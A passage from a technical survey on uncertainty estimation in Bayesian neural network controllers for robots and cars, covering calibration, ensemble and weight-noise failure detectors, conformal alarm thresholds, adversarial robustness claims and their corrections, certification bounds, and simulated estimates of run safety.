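An alarm based on disagreement responds to the spread of the draws, which is only part of the error. If $u_w$ is the command from one draw, $\bar u$ the mean command and $u^*$ the correct one, then

$$\mathbb{E}_w\big[(u_w-u^*)^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\big[(u_w-\bar u)^2\big]}_{\text{spread}} + \underbrace{(\bar u-u^*)^2}_{\text{shared error}}.$$

If the draws have a standard deviation of 1 degree but their average is 10 degrees off, the average squared error is 101 square degrees, and the alarm responds only to the 1 square degree that comes from their spread. This could happen if the car had learned to follow the white line on its right and a new road had a cycle lane with its own white line, because every draw might follow the wrong line.

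Approximations to the posterior can make such errors more likely. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) notes that variational methods that treat the weights as independent can underestimate the variance in gaps between regions of training data. A car's controller trained on gentle bends and hairpins could therefore be overconfident on medium bends. With dropout, the variance collapses if the dropout rate is too low, and the predictions deteriorate if it is too high, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026). Both of the Georgia Tech trials above used concrete dropout, which learns the rate from data.

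Römer and colleagues warn that a shift in the inputs is not a reliable sign that a modern robot policy is about to fail. A change of lighting may make every image unfamiliar without affecting the steering, while an ordinary-looking image can hide a patch of ice.

### Calibration and its effect on a robot

An uncertainty estimate is well calibrated if its predicted intervals contain the true value as often as they should. For example, 90% intervals for the steering angle should contain the correct angle nine times in ten. How much calibration matters depends on how the controller uses the estimate. For a single network with a tuned threshold, uncertainty only has to be higher in more dangerous situations. The lowest-variance rule compares networks with different sensors and structures, so their uncertainties must be on a common scale. A controller that uses the variance to calculate a safety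 margin needs accurate values.

Ataei and Dhiman (2024), in *DADEE*, measured calibration near and far from the training data, then checked whether better calibration kept a simulated robot out of trouble. They started with a one-dimensional problem, fitting the curve $y=x^3/5-x$ from 513 noisy points. The points covered two separate intervals, and the test included the gap between them and the regions beyond. The calibration error compares the nominal level of each interval with the fraction of points it actually contains:

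$$\text{RMSCE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big(p-\text{fraction of points inside the } p\text{-interval}\big)^2}.$$

Perfect calibration gives zero, and intervals that never contain the truth give about 0.58.

The methods had opposite weaknesses. Variance between networks shrinks as data accumulate, even though the noise in the data remains, so methods that use this variance were overconfident near the training data. A second network trained to predict the first one's errors did well there, but it had no errors to learn from elsewhere. Ataei and Dhiman's own method, DADEE, adds the two:

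$$\sigma^2(x) = \underbrace{g(x)}_{\text{predicted squared error}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\big(f_l(x)-\bar f(x)\big)^2}_{\text{disagreement between } L \text{ networks}}.$$

The disagreement comes from an anchored ensemble. An ensemble is a group of separately trained networks, and anchoring means that training pulls each network towards its own random draw from the prior. This makes the group an approximate sample from a Bayesian posterior, so the categories of BNN and ensemble overlap.

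For the robot test, a simulated wheeled robot had to circle a couch without hitting it or the walls. The networks modelled the plant and did not steer, so the result bears only indirectly on BNN controllers. At each step, a separate optimiser chose the action, subject to a safety condition:

$$\mathbb{E}[S(x,u)] - \zeta - c(p)\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[S(x,u)]}\;\ge 0.$$

$S$ is positive if the action keeps the robot from closing in on an obstacle too fast, $\zeta$ is a fixed margin, and $p$ is the required probability of meeting the condition. The multiplier $c(p)$, which turns uncertainty into extra distance, is zero at $p=0.5$ and about 1.28 at $p=0.9$. The error rate is the share of steps that failed, out of those where an obstacle constrained the action.

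| Source of the variance | Calibration error near the data | Calibration error away from the data | Robot's error rate at $p=0.5$ | Robot's error rate at $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.285 | 0.510 | 8.9% | 3.7% |
| Anchored ensemble | 0.491 | 0.196 | 5.8% | 0.4% |
| Predicted error only | 0.067 | 0.238 | 21.7% | 0.9% |
| DADEE | 0.066 | 0.080 | 4.4% | 0.3% |

A robot that ignored uncertainty had an error rate of 24.2%. At $p=0.9$ all four methods did far better, and dropout had the highest error rate of the four. Ataei and Dhiman also found that dropout's variance changed erratically between nearly identical inputs, because every evaluation drops a different set of units. The calibration figures near the data don't apply to the model car's networks, because those networks had an aleatoric output and Ataei and Dhiman's dropout version has none.

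The column for $p=0.5$ shows the effect of a more accurate plant model separately from the effect of the variance, a distinction the paper does not make. At that setting the multiplier is zero or very nearly zero, so the variance should not influence the robot. Yet the error rates with dropout, the anchored ensemble and DADEE were between 4% and 9%, compared with 24.2% for the robot that ignored uncertainty. These three methods average several predictions, so a more accurate plant model probably explains most of the drop. The method with only a predicted error uses a single network as its model, and its error rate was 21.7%, close to that of the robot that ignored uncertainty.

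Raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.9 shows the effect of the uncertainty margin. It cut the error rate from 21.7% to 0.9% for the single-network method and from 5.8% to 0.4% for the anchored ensemble. This is good evidence for reasoning about uncertainty when choosing an action, but the single-network method achieved its reduction without any distribution over weights. A larger fixed margin $\zeta$ might have prevented many of the same errors, but Ataei and Dhiman didn't compare against one.

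DADEE's lead over the anchored ensemble is too small to be strong evidence that DADEE is better. The two have the same kind of average prediction, so they should behave alike at $p=0.5$, but their rates there differed by 1.4 percentage points. The anchored ensemble did better than DADEE at $p=0.6$ and $p=0.7$.

Very high uncertainty can leave the optimiser with no action that meets the safety condition. Ataei and Dhiman's method then retrains the model and, if that doesn't help, scales the uncertainty down until an action qualifies. Scaling it down removes part of the robot's safety margin when its model is least reliable. Stopping would be more cautious where the robot can do so safely.

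### Deep ensembles and other detectors

A deep ensemble is a set of ordinary networks trained separately from different starting weights. Disagreement between them can trigger an alarm, just as disagreement between draws from a BNN can. On Ataei and Dhiman's curve, a plain deep ensemble was almost as badly calibrated away from the data as dropout (0.474 against 0.510), and anchoring improved its calibration. Their robot test left out the plain ensemble and compared dropout only with the anchored kind.

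More recent work concerns vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into the movements of a robot arm. Römer and colleagues built small ensembles of these models and used disagreement between the members to detect failures. They report an overall accuracy 8 percentage points higher than existing methods. But each extra member needs its own training, which takes a lot of computation for models this large. Dropout isn't a ready substitute because many of these models were trained without it.

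Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested a method that resembles a BNN but takes less computation. They made four copies of the trained model, added random noise to some of each copy's weights, and measured how much the copies' actions differed from each other and from the original's. Each copy kept its noise for the whole run, as in the single-draw arrangement. The original model steered the arm, so the noise never affected the arm's movements. The strength of the noise did not depend on the training data, so the noise represents uncertainty about the weights more crudely than a posterior does.

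They compared this method with four others. Two measure how much the model's actions vary when it generates several from the same weights. The other two look for unfamiliar patterns in the model's internal activity. The score in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run triggers a stronger alarm than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | Average over 12 simulated changes | Real arm, new cup |
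|---|---|---|
| Random weight noise | 0.866 | 0.862 |
| Variance of sampled actions | 0.814 | 0.803 |
| Entropy of sampled actions | 0.843 | 0.716 |
| Novelty, random network distillation | 0.736 | 0.948 |
| Novelty, distance to known clusters | 0.625 | 0.822 |

In simulation, weight noise was a better detector than the variance of sampled actions under all 12 changes, but it scored below its average when the team moved objects in one group of tasks. There, 79% of runs failed, and weight noise scored only 0.640. The variance of sampled actions scored 0.484, slightly worse than guessing. The controller made many confident errors, and weight noise exposed only some of them.

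On the real arm, a novelty detector did best. Lee and Har suggest that novelty is a better guide to failure when the robot has only one task. The test had just 50 runs, 20 of them failures, so the ranking could change with more data. The strength of the noise also had to be tuned using recorded failures. The best value was 0.6 in simulation and 0.1 on the real arm, where 0.3 lowered the score to 0.400. Lee and Har did not include a deep ensemble, so it is unclear whether weight noise can replace one.

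Keller and colleagues did compare their method with an ensemble of two policies. They leave the trained policy alone and measure how far a new observation lies from the training demonstrations, using the policy's own internal representation. If $z$ is the new observation in that representation and $Z$ the set of training observations, the score is

$$v(z) = k(z,z)-k(z,Z)\,\big(K_{ZZ}+\lambda I\big)^{-1}k(Z,z),$$

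where $k$ measures similarity, $K_{ZZ}$ contains the similarities among the training observations and $\lambda$ is a small constant. The score is close to 1 far from all demonstrations and close to 0 next to one. On a standard set of simulated tasks, it was about as good as the ensemble at ranking tasks by failure rate and at choosing which situations to refer to a stronger policy. It was also up to about 50 times faster to compute. It can still miss an unfamiliar scene if the policy represents that scene in the same way as a familiar one.

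Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, also use a signal from the process by which a single model generates actions, and report that it matches or beats detectors that need more computation. Slowness has become an argument against sampling in general. *ELLIPSE* (2026) describes the delay from dropout and ensembles as prohibitive for real-time robots, although the model car drew ten samples from each of three networks 20 times a second. For a failure alarm, then, several alternatives to a weight distribution need less computation and sometimes work better.

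### Setting the alarm level

A designer can use conformal prediction to set the threshold from successful runs alone. Lee and Har record the highest alarm score in each of $N$ successful runs and set the threshold at the $k$-th lowest of these scores, where $k=\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ and $\alpha$ is the acceptable false alarm rate. With 50 runs and $\alpha=0.05$, the threshold is the second-highest score. If future successful runs resemble the recorded ones, at most 5% will trigger a false alarm. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) uses the same family of methods to avoid collecting examples of failure.

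One false alarm in 20 trips would be a nuisance in a car, and guaranteeing a rate of one in 1,000 requires at least 999 successful calibration runs. The guarantee also doesn't cover missed failures, and it no longer holds when conditions change, which is when an alarm matters most. Under the 12 simulated changes, Lee and Har's method had a balanced accuracy of 76%, which is the average of the share of failures it caught and the share of successful runs in which it raised no alarm.

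### Faults that several networks share

Reliability engineers call a fault that disables several components at once a common-cause failure. Even a small share of such faults can cancel most of the benefit of a backup. If three backups each fail on 1% of laps, and a tenth of those failures have a cause shared by all three, the car loses all three on at least one lap in a thousand, compared with one in a million if the failures were independent.

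The three networks on the model car use different sensors, which protects them from a fault in any one sensor. But they learned from the same expert on the same 100 laps, and that expert relied on GPS. If the GPS had been 20 centimetres off during those laps, the expert would have driven 20 centimetres off its intended line, and all three networks would have learned to do the same. Their outputs would agree, and their variances would stay low.

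Driving the oval in the opposite direction would cause a different problem, since none of the three networks was trained on views from that direction. All three variances might rise, as they should, but the lowest-variance rule would still pick a network because it can't reject all three. Adding a threshold like the one in the 2018 trial would let the car stop or call the expert when even the lowest variance is too high.

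Separately trained networks can also share faults. Keller and colleagues note that members of an ensemble often converge to similar functions, as do samples of weights. Training the networks on recordings from different tracks and experts would make their faults less alike.

### Changing controllers while moving

A correct alarm can still come too late for the fallback controller to prevent a failure. Suppose a car is drifting towards the lane line at 0.5 metres per second, with 0.4 metres to go, and the fallback can reduce the drift by 1 metre per second every second. The fallback needs 0.125 metres to stop the drift, so it has to take over within 0.55 seconds, or 11 steps at 20 steps a second. Averaging the uncertainty over recent steps is a common way to ignore isolated spikes, but it can delay the alarm. In Lee and Har's simulations, the detector averaged five scores and got a new one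 only after every ten actions. When it caught a failure, the alarm came on average 56% of the way through the run.

A threshold on uncertainty does not account for this deadline. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes switching logic that does. It calculates which states the system could reach in the near future and passes control to a safety controller if it finds a danger. This requires a model of the plant, but it can catch a network that is steering towards the lane line with low uncertainty.

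Frequent switching between controllers can also destabilise the loop, as can redrawing the weights at every step. On the model car, the choice of network could change 20 times a second. A minimum time between changes would limit the switching, as would requiring the new network's variance to be clearly lower, but both would slow the response to a real fault. Lee and colleagues leave safe and stable switching to future work. Their car may have stayed stable because all three networks imitate one expert and give similar commands when their sensors work, so switching barely moves the wheels. Networks trained by different experts would share fewer faults, but their commands would differ more at each change.

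## Tests with small and adversarial changes to the input

A person could see the noise that crashed each of the model car's networks. Neural networks can also fail because of adversarial attacks, which are changes to the input chosen to cause harm and can be too small to notice. In *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023) study BNNs that advise an aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. They cite earlier attack tests and a proof about idealised BNNs as signs that BNNs are a promising defence. But the proof concerns averaged predictions in a limit that no real network reaches, and the best-known tests used image classifiers, so it isn't obvious how much of this evidence applies to steering.

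### Why the average can resist an attack

The most common attacks use the gradient of the network's loss with respect to its input. For an image, the gradient shows which way to change each pixel to increase the loss fastest. An attacker can take one step in that direction or many small ones, keeping the change to each pixel below a chosen limit.

Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, argue that these directions can cancel in a BNN. A car with two sensors, both measuring its offset from the lane centre, shows how. Its controller is $u = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where $u$ is the car's sideways speed. In every recording the sensors agree and the teacher steers with $u=-x$. The data therefore fix the sum $w_1+w_2=-1$ but leave the difference $d=w_1-w_2$ free:

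$$u = -\frac{x_1+x_2}{2} + d\,\frac{x_1-x_2}{2}.$$

An attacker who raises one reading by 10 cm and lowers the other by 10 cm changes $u$ by $0.1d$. If the two weights have independent standard normal priors, $d$ still has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 1.4 after training. The attack may therefore cause a large change in either direction in the action computed from a single draw of the weights, but it doesn't change the action averaged over the posterior.

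The argument for neural networks has the same form. Real camera images occupy a thin surface, the data manifold, within the space of all possible pixel patterns. A perfectly trained network has zero loss everywhere on this surface, so its loss can grow only in directions that lead off it. Carbone and colleagues show that for every such network there is another that fits the data equally well and has the opposite gradient in those directions. If the posterior gives both networks equal weight, their gradients cancel when averaged.

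### What the proof requires

The 2020 version assumes an extremely wide network, unlimited data, complete training, the exact posterior and a prior that doesn't favour any of the networks that fit. In *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022), the same six researchers call the earlier cancellation a conjecture. A network with the opposite gradient always exists, but the gradients cancel only if the two networks are equally probable. The researchers prove that they are for infinitely wide networks with independent normal priors, provided the data manifold is a linear subspace. The new proof covers regression, which is closer to steering, and no longer requires unlimited data for the cancellation.

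If valid inputs form a linear subspace, the average of any two is also valid. Readings from two sensors that always agree meet this condition. Road photographs don't, because averaging two of them produces a double exposure rather than a picture of a road. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the cancellation to hold approximately when valid inputs lie on a curved surface, since nearby training points usually influence a prediction most.

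If a controller reads only offset, heading and speed, and these vary independently, the recordings can fill the whole input space, so no direction leads off the surface. By the same analysis, a perfectly trained ordinary network is then as well protected as a BNN. Bayesian averaging can help more with camera images, which are highly redundant, but the linear condition fails for them.

A zero gradient also shows only that very small changes to the input have almost no effect. Suppose the averaged controller contained an extra term, $5(x_1-x_2)^2$. The term's gradient would be zero wherever the sensor readings were equal, but a 20 cm difference between them would change the sideways speed by 0.2 metres per second.

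Bortolussi and colleagues tested the regression result on a small problem with two inputs that were always equal. With 512 hidden neurons and an assumed noise level of 0.4 in the training data, the averaged BNN prediction had an average slope of 0.013 in the direction where the inputs disagree, about a ninth of the ordinary network's 0.123. Lowering the assumed noise level to 0.1, which narrows the posterior, raised the BNN's slope to 0.048, more than a third of the ordinary network's.

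The BNN's average slope was at least 1.2 along the line where the inputs agree, because the correct answer changes along that line. A controller also has to respond to changes in such directions. If both of the car's sensors read 10 cm too far to the left, the error looks like a real change of position, so every draw steers to correct it, and so does their average. This differs from classifying an image of a shoe, where the correct label stays the same if the shoe moves slightly.

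### Attack tests on image classifiers

Carbone and colleagues trained BNNs on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). The averaged gradient shrank as they included more draws and settled near zero at about 100 draws. They then attacked 500 images from each collection, changing each pixel by up to a tenth of its range. The BNN trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo still classified 96% of the digits correctly after a one-step attack and 97% after a repeated-step attack.

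Random pixel changes of the same size reduced the network's accuracy to 85%. A good attack should do at least as much damage as random changes because it searches for the most harmful one, so these attacks evidently missed some harmful changes. Carbone and colleagues interpret the comparison as evidence that vanishing gradients make gradient-based attacks ineffective. That is right for the attacks they ran, but it doesn't show that the network would withstand a better attack.

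The 2022 results were less favourable, though BNNs still had the advantage. The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network withstood 86% of repeated-step attacks on digits, compared with 51% for a variational network and 33% for an ordinary network. BNNs also did better against an attack that estimates the gradient by repeatedly querying the network.

Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, examined the public code behind these and other claims and found several errors. The code averaged the gradients of each draw's loss, whereas a stronger attack uses the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss. Some of the networks' raw scores were so large that the calculation overflowed, which set many gradients to zero. The code also applied the softmax function twice. Softmax turns scores into probabilities, and with ten classes, a second softmax turns a prediction of 100% into 23%, which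 makes the loss much less sensitive to the input.

After Feng and colleagues corrected these errors, digit accuracy fell from the reported 97% to 2.2% for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and from 93.8% to less than 0.1% for variational inference. They also found the double softmax in two other studies. One attacked a single random draw instead of the average. The other reported that dropout uncertainty could detect attacks, but its code also cropped the noisy comparison images incorrectly.

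They then ran their own tests with four ways of approximating the posterior: Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, dropout, Bayes by Backprop and function-space variational inference, which works with the functions a network can represent instead of its separate weights. The third dataset, CIFAR-10, contains small colour photographs. Without an attack, every network classified more than 92% of images correctly. The table gives the accuracy after a 40-step attack. Random guessing would score 10%.

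| Training method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.6% | 6.7% | Not tested |
| Dropout | 0.5% | 5.4% | 4.2% |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.6% | 5.5% | 5.3% |
| Function-space variational inference | 0.6% | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| Ordinary network | 1.1% | 8.0% | 4.7% |

The attack on digits could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of its range, three times as much as in the 2020 tests. But Feng and colleagues report no significant difference between Bayesian and ordinary networks under weaker attacks either. Because Hamiltonian Monte Carlo takes so much computation, they could apply it only to a network with 100,000 parameters, so they leave open how larger networks trained this way would perform.

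They don't dispute the theorem, but their results indicate that practical BNNs are too far from its assumptions to benefit much. The query-based tests of 2022 avoid the mistakes in calculating gradients, but an attacker who must estimate the gradient from queries has less information than one who knows the weights. Good performance in these tests therefore can't outweigh failure against an attacker who knows the weights.

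### Attacks on the uncertainty estimate

A car that hands over control when its BNN is uncertain might stay safe under an attack that fools its steering network, provided the attack raises the uncertainty. Feng and colleagues tested this idea on classifiers. They mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, discarded the most uncertain ones first, and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over a range of discard rates. Perfect detection would score 87.5%, random discarding 50%, and the worst possible detector 12.5%.

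The strongest attack first changed the prediction and then lowered the uncertainty. On images of digits, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 60%, while the other three methods scored between 18% and 27%. Those three were mostly more certain about the attacked images than about the clean ones. A car that used one of them and handed over control when the method was uncertain would tend to do so on normal images and keep driving on attacked ones. On images of clothing, even Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 41%.

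Small changes could also make unfamiliar images look familiar to a network. When Feng and colleagues slightly altered pictures of clothing, networks trained on digits were more certain about many of them than about real digits. In a car, the same weakness could keep the alarm from going off on an unfamiliar road.

Random noise was much less of a problem than the attacks. All four methods scored above 98% on an equal mixture of clean digits and digits with Gaussian noise whose standard deviation matched the attack strength. The 87.5% ceiling doesn't apply here because the networks classified most of the noisy digits correctly. Many sensor errors are closer to random noise than to an attack, so the attack results may be too pessimistic for a controller that nobody is trying to mislead. But these tests don't show that BNNs handle ordinary noise better than other networks do.

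### Certifying a region of inputs

An attack test can find a harmful change but can't prove that none exists. Wicker and colleagues calculate bounds that cover every input in a region $T$, such as all sensor readings within 10 cm of the true offset. For a set $S$ of acceptable outputs, they bound two quantities. The first, probabilistic robustness, is

$$P_{\text{safe}}(T,S)=\Pr_{w}\big(\pi_w(x)\in S \text{ for all } x\in T\big),$$

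the probability that one network drawn from the posterior gives acceptable outputs throughout the region. The second, decision robustness, concerns the averaged prediction: whether $\mathbb{E}_w[\pi_w(x)]$ stays in $S$ for every $x$ in $T$. For a controller, the first quantity applies to a single draw and the second to the averaged action.

The calculation bounds $P_{\text{safe}}$ using small boxes of weights. For example, the controller $u=wx$ might have a normally distributed weight $w$ with mean −1 and standard deviation 0.1, an offset $x$ between 0.4 and 0.6, and acceptable actions between −0.7 and −0.3. For weights between −1.1 and −0.9, the action always lies between −0.66 and −0.36, so every weight in this box is safe. The box holds 68% of the posterior, so $P_{\text{safe}}$ is at least 68%. The true value is about 95%, and adding more boxes would bring the bound closer to it. Boxes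 of weights that certainly fail give an upper bound in the same way.

The method passes these ranges from layer to layer of the network, and they usually become wider than the true ranges. Wicker and colleagues note that the number of sampled boxes must grow with the square of the number of hidden neurons to keep the same accuracy. Even then, the bounds may not converge to the true value.

Wicker and colleagues' main test used 40 small BNNs, which choose among five instructions: no turn, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. They divided the possible encounters with another aircraft into 1.8 million boxes. In about 74% of the boxes, the bounds showed that more than 98% of draws of the weights would give the correct instruction everywhere in the box. In about 21%, they showed that fewer than 5% of draws would. The remaining boxes fell between these thresholds or had bounds too loose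 to decide. Strong turns had the worst results, with 53% of boxes certified safe for one direction and 55% for the other. Wicker and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few examples of strong turns.

A box can be "unsafe" here without being dangerous, because a weak left turn in place of a strong one counts as a failure, just as a right turn would. Even a perfect network would fail in a box where the correct instruction changes partway through.

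The published settings are hard to reconcile with these totals. Wicker and colleagues describe using five weight boxes, each extending 2.5 standard deviations either side of a sampled weight vector. For a single weight, that range holds at most 98.8% of a normal distribution, but a box has to contain all the weights at once, so the probabilities multiply. According to the paper, the networks have about 5,000 parameters. Even with 1,000, five boxes would hold at most about 0.002% of the posterior, far too little to certify 98%.

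The tests of decision robustness used larger input regions and bounded the probability that the averaged prediction assigns to an instruction. With variational inference, the upper and lower bounds were 0.08 apart on average and never more than about 0.16. With Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the average gap was 0.11, but the largest was 0.72, which makes those bounds nearly useless. The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network still had the higher certified lower bounds.

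The method also works on a larger network, with 471,000 parameters, that distinguishes speed-limit signs from warning signs. For one speed-limit sign, it gave a proven lower bound of 0.81 on the probability of the correct class under any change of up to 2/255 per pixel, a quarter of the strength that Feng and colleagues used on colour photographs. The network had also undergone adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs altered to cause errors, so its robustness doesn't come from uncertain weights alone.

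These bounds measure how robust a particular BNN is, without comparing it with an ordinary network. Engineers can certify ordinary networks by similar methods, and the task is easier because only the input varies.

### From one prediction to a closed loop

The two-sensor car shows how much the effect of an attack depends on how the controller uses its weights. Suppose the 20 cm disagreement persists, the car updates its action 20 times a second, and its offset changes at speed $u$. The disagreement doesn't affect the averaged action. If the controller keeps a single draw of its weights, the car settles at an offset of $0.1d$ metres from the lane centre, with a standard deviation of 14 cm across draws. If it draws new weights at every step, most of the errors cancel and the standard deviation of the offset is about 2 cm.

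Acting at random therefore does less harm here than keeping one random draw, but it doesn't beat a fixed controller. The mean-weight controller uses −0.5 for both weights, so the disagreement doesn't affect its action. In a nonlinear network, the mean-weight controller and the averaged action might not both have this advantage. Bortolussi and colleagues stress that their theorem concerns only the average, and that the gradients of individual draws generally do not vanish.

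The effect of a small steering error depends on the closed loop, whereas a classifier's error affects accuracy only if it changes the label. Suppose that at each step an attack displaces the car by 1 cm and the loop multiplies any existing displacement by $a$. If $a=0.9$, feedback keeps the total below 10 cm, and the car could probably recover from one badly misread image. If $a=1.05$, the total reaches about 3.5 metres after 60 steps, or three seconds, so changes too small to alter any image label could take the car off the road.

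The theorem also covers only inputs on the data manifold, which the camera's view may leave when the car drifts towards the verge. In Bortolussi and colleagues' regression example, the gradients no longer cancelled at inputs away from the data, and their size depended strongly on the assumed noise level.

Certifying a controller on single inputs doesn't certify it for a whole drive. Suppose 98% of weight draws are safe in each of 60 successive regions. A controller that draws new weights at every step would have only about a 30% chance of using a safe draw in all 60. If it used a single draw for the whole drive, the chance could be as high as 98% if the same draws failed everywhere, or as low as zero if different draws failed in different regions.

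There is little direct evidence from control. The sensor noise in the model car's trial was neither small nor adversarial. Bortolussi and colleagues also cite earlier observations that BNNs were more robust in reinforcement learning. A fair test would train a BNN controller and an ordinary one on the same data, attack each while it drives, and measure how far the car strays rather than how many single predictions change.

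Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks*, extend the weight-box method from single predictions to whole trajectories. However, their BNN models the plant, and the controller is deterministic.

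## Estimates of the probability that a run is safe

A designer can estimate how often a controller leaves the road by simulating many runs and counting the failures. A statistical bound then limits how far the observed failure rate is likely to be from the true rate. This method works for any controller, Bayesian or not, because the designer doesn't need to know what happens inside the network. With a BNN, though, the designer has to decide whether the controller's weights, the weather or the plant change between runs. Estimates that two controllers are 99% safe can therefore refer to different probabilities.

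### Sampling networks and counting

Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, used this kind of counting for single predictions. They wanted the probability that a network drawn from the posterior changes its answer somewhere in a region around a given input. Once someone has drawn the weights, the network is an ordinary one, and existing verification tools can check it. Each draw is therefore like a toss of a biased coin, and the fraction of draws that pass is an estimate $\hat p$ of the true probability $p$. Hoeffding's inequality, which the paper lists as a Chernoff bound, gives the number of draws needed:

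$$\Pr\big(|\hat p-p|>\theta\big)\le\gamma \quad\text{if}\quad n > \frac{1}{2\theta^2}\ln\frac{2}{\gamma}.$$

Cardelli and colleagues accepted an error $\theta$ of 0.075 and a 7.5% risk $\gamma$ of exceeding it, which requires 292 draws. Checking each drawn network can be slow, so they recalculated the required number after every draw. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 need fewer draws to estimate, and 181 are enough if the running confidence interval lies entirely above 0.9.

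Cardelli and colleagues tested classifiers of digits and traffic signs. For a network trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the share of weight draws that were robust fell gradually as the region of inputs grew. With dropout, the share went abruptly from nearly all to nearly none, so the draws tended to fail together. A controller with that property would get little redundancy from having many weight vectors, whether it redrew its weights or averaged over them. Cardelli and colleagues suggest that dropout may underestimate the uncertainty.

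For a controller, a simulated run replaces the verification check. The designer samples weights and conditions, runs the closed loop, and records whether it entered an unsafe state, repeating this to estimate the probability that a run is safe. Unlike a PAC-Bayes bound, this estimate also covers controllers that average the action over sampled weights or use the mean weights, but it requires new runs.

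### How many runs are enough

An error of 0.05 at 95% confidence takes

$$n > \frac{\ln 40}{2\times 0.05^2} \approx 738$$

runs. The number is the same for a network with ten weights or ten million, and for a simple road or a difficult one. Reducing the error to 0.005 takes a hundred times as many runs.

An estimate with an error of 0.05 is too coarse to establish a failure rate of one in a million, so rare failures need a different calculation. Suppose the designer wants to show that the rate is below $p$ and sees no failures in $n$ runs. If the rate were $p$ or more, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most $(1-p)^n$. Requiring this to be 5% or less gives $n\approx 3/p$. For a failure rate below $10^{-8}$, that means about $3\times10^8$ runs without a failure. If each run lasts a minute, this is 570 years of driving, or about seven months on a thousand simulators running in real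 time. A plan that tolerates one failure needs about $4.7\times10^8$ runs. The designer has to start the count again after retraining the network. The simulator would also have to be accurate enough to reproduce failures that happen once in a hundred million runs, which is probably harder to achieve than the number of runs.

Random weights make small probabilities matter more. Suppose that a controller draws new weights 20 times a second, and each draw has an independent one-in-a-million chance of producing an action from which the car can't recover. An hour of driving contains 72,000 draws, so the chance of at least one fatal action is

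$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{72{,}000} \approx 7\%.$$

To bring the hourly risk down to $10^{-8}$, the chance per draw would have to be below about $1.4\times10^{-13}$.

When the controller draws its weights only once, the risk depends on that draw. If one weight vector in a million fails in every situation and the others never fail, the chance of failure is one in a million however long the car drives. If each vector instead fails in a few rare situations of its own, the hourly risk could again approach 7%. Tests of separate actions can't distinguish these cases, which is a good reason to simulate whole runs. A single draw also lets the designer draw the weights before testing and then test that network alone, as with any ordinary network.

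### End-to-end driving in a simulator

Michelmore and colleagues applied the counting method to whole runs in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Their network received a 64-by-48-pixel greyscale image from one camera at the front of the car and returned a steering angle. The training data came from manual driving and the simulator's autopilot. The data covered a right turn at a roundabout and a straight road with and without a stationary vehicle in the way, all in clear weather at noon.

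The car follows the steering class to which the BNN assigns the highest probability, so its action for a given image is deterministic. The probability of safety in these trials is therefore the share of simulated runs under varying conditions that are safe, not the share of weight draws that produce a safe run.

In the roundabout test, the car started about 10 metres from the entrance and had to take the first exit without crossing the safety boundaries. Michelmore and colleagues varied the weather and compared three ways of approximating the posterior. Each estimate has a margin of ±0.05.

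| Approximation | Estimated probability of a safe run | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Variational inference | 0.91 | Veered into the centre lane |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.766 | Paths spread too widely |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.58 | Failed in rain |

Dropout was the only method with a perfect score in the weather it had trained in. Its estimate was 0.87 without the rainy runs and 0.58 with them, exactly the drop we would expect if a third of the runs were rainy and the car failed all of them. If only one run in ten had been rainy, the same controller, still failing every rainy run, would have scored about 0.78. An estimate like this depends on the mix of weather the tester chose as well as on the controller, and the error margin doesn't account for a poor choice of mix.

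Hamiltonian Monte Carlo makes the fewest assumptions about the posterior, yet the car drove worse with it than with variational inference. Michelmore and colleagues attribute this to its wide variance. The car steers by the most likely class rather than by random draws, so the variance presumably affected driving through that choice, which can be unstable when several classes have similar probabilities. A more accurate posterior therefore doesn't necessarily improve driving, at least when the controller chooses actions this way.

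The paper doesn't give the number of runs or the confidence level for its error margins, though 95% confidence would have required 738 runs per estimate. It also doesn't include a roundabout test of an ordinary network, so the figures rank three Bayesian controllers but don't show that any of them is safer than an ordinary one.

In the second test, Michelmore and colleagues checked whether uncertainty gives warning of a collision. The car started 40 metres from an obstacle in unfamiliar conditions. They first let it drive without protection and tracked how its uncertainty changed on the approach. They then added a system based on decision confidence, the share of weight draws whose steering falls within a set distance of the chosen angle. If this share fell below 70%, the car slowed down and alerted the operator. Below 60%, it braked and signalled the operator to take over. The car also slowed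 down if the mutual information was above 0.45. Mutual information is high when each draw gives one class a high probability but that class differs between draws.

Without the system, the variational network's estimated probability of safety was 0.00. With it, the estimate was 0.90, again with margins of 0.05. The mutual information rose sharply as the car neared the obstacle. In the familiar setting, the car remained safe in every run and no run triggered a request for help, so the improvement did not come from constant stopping.

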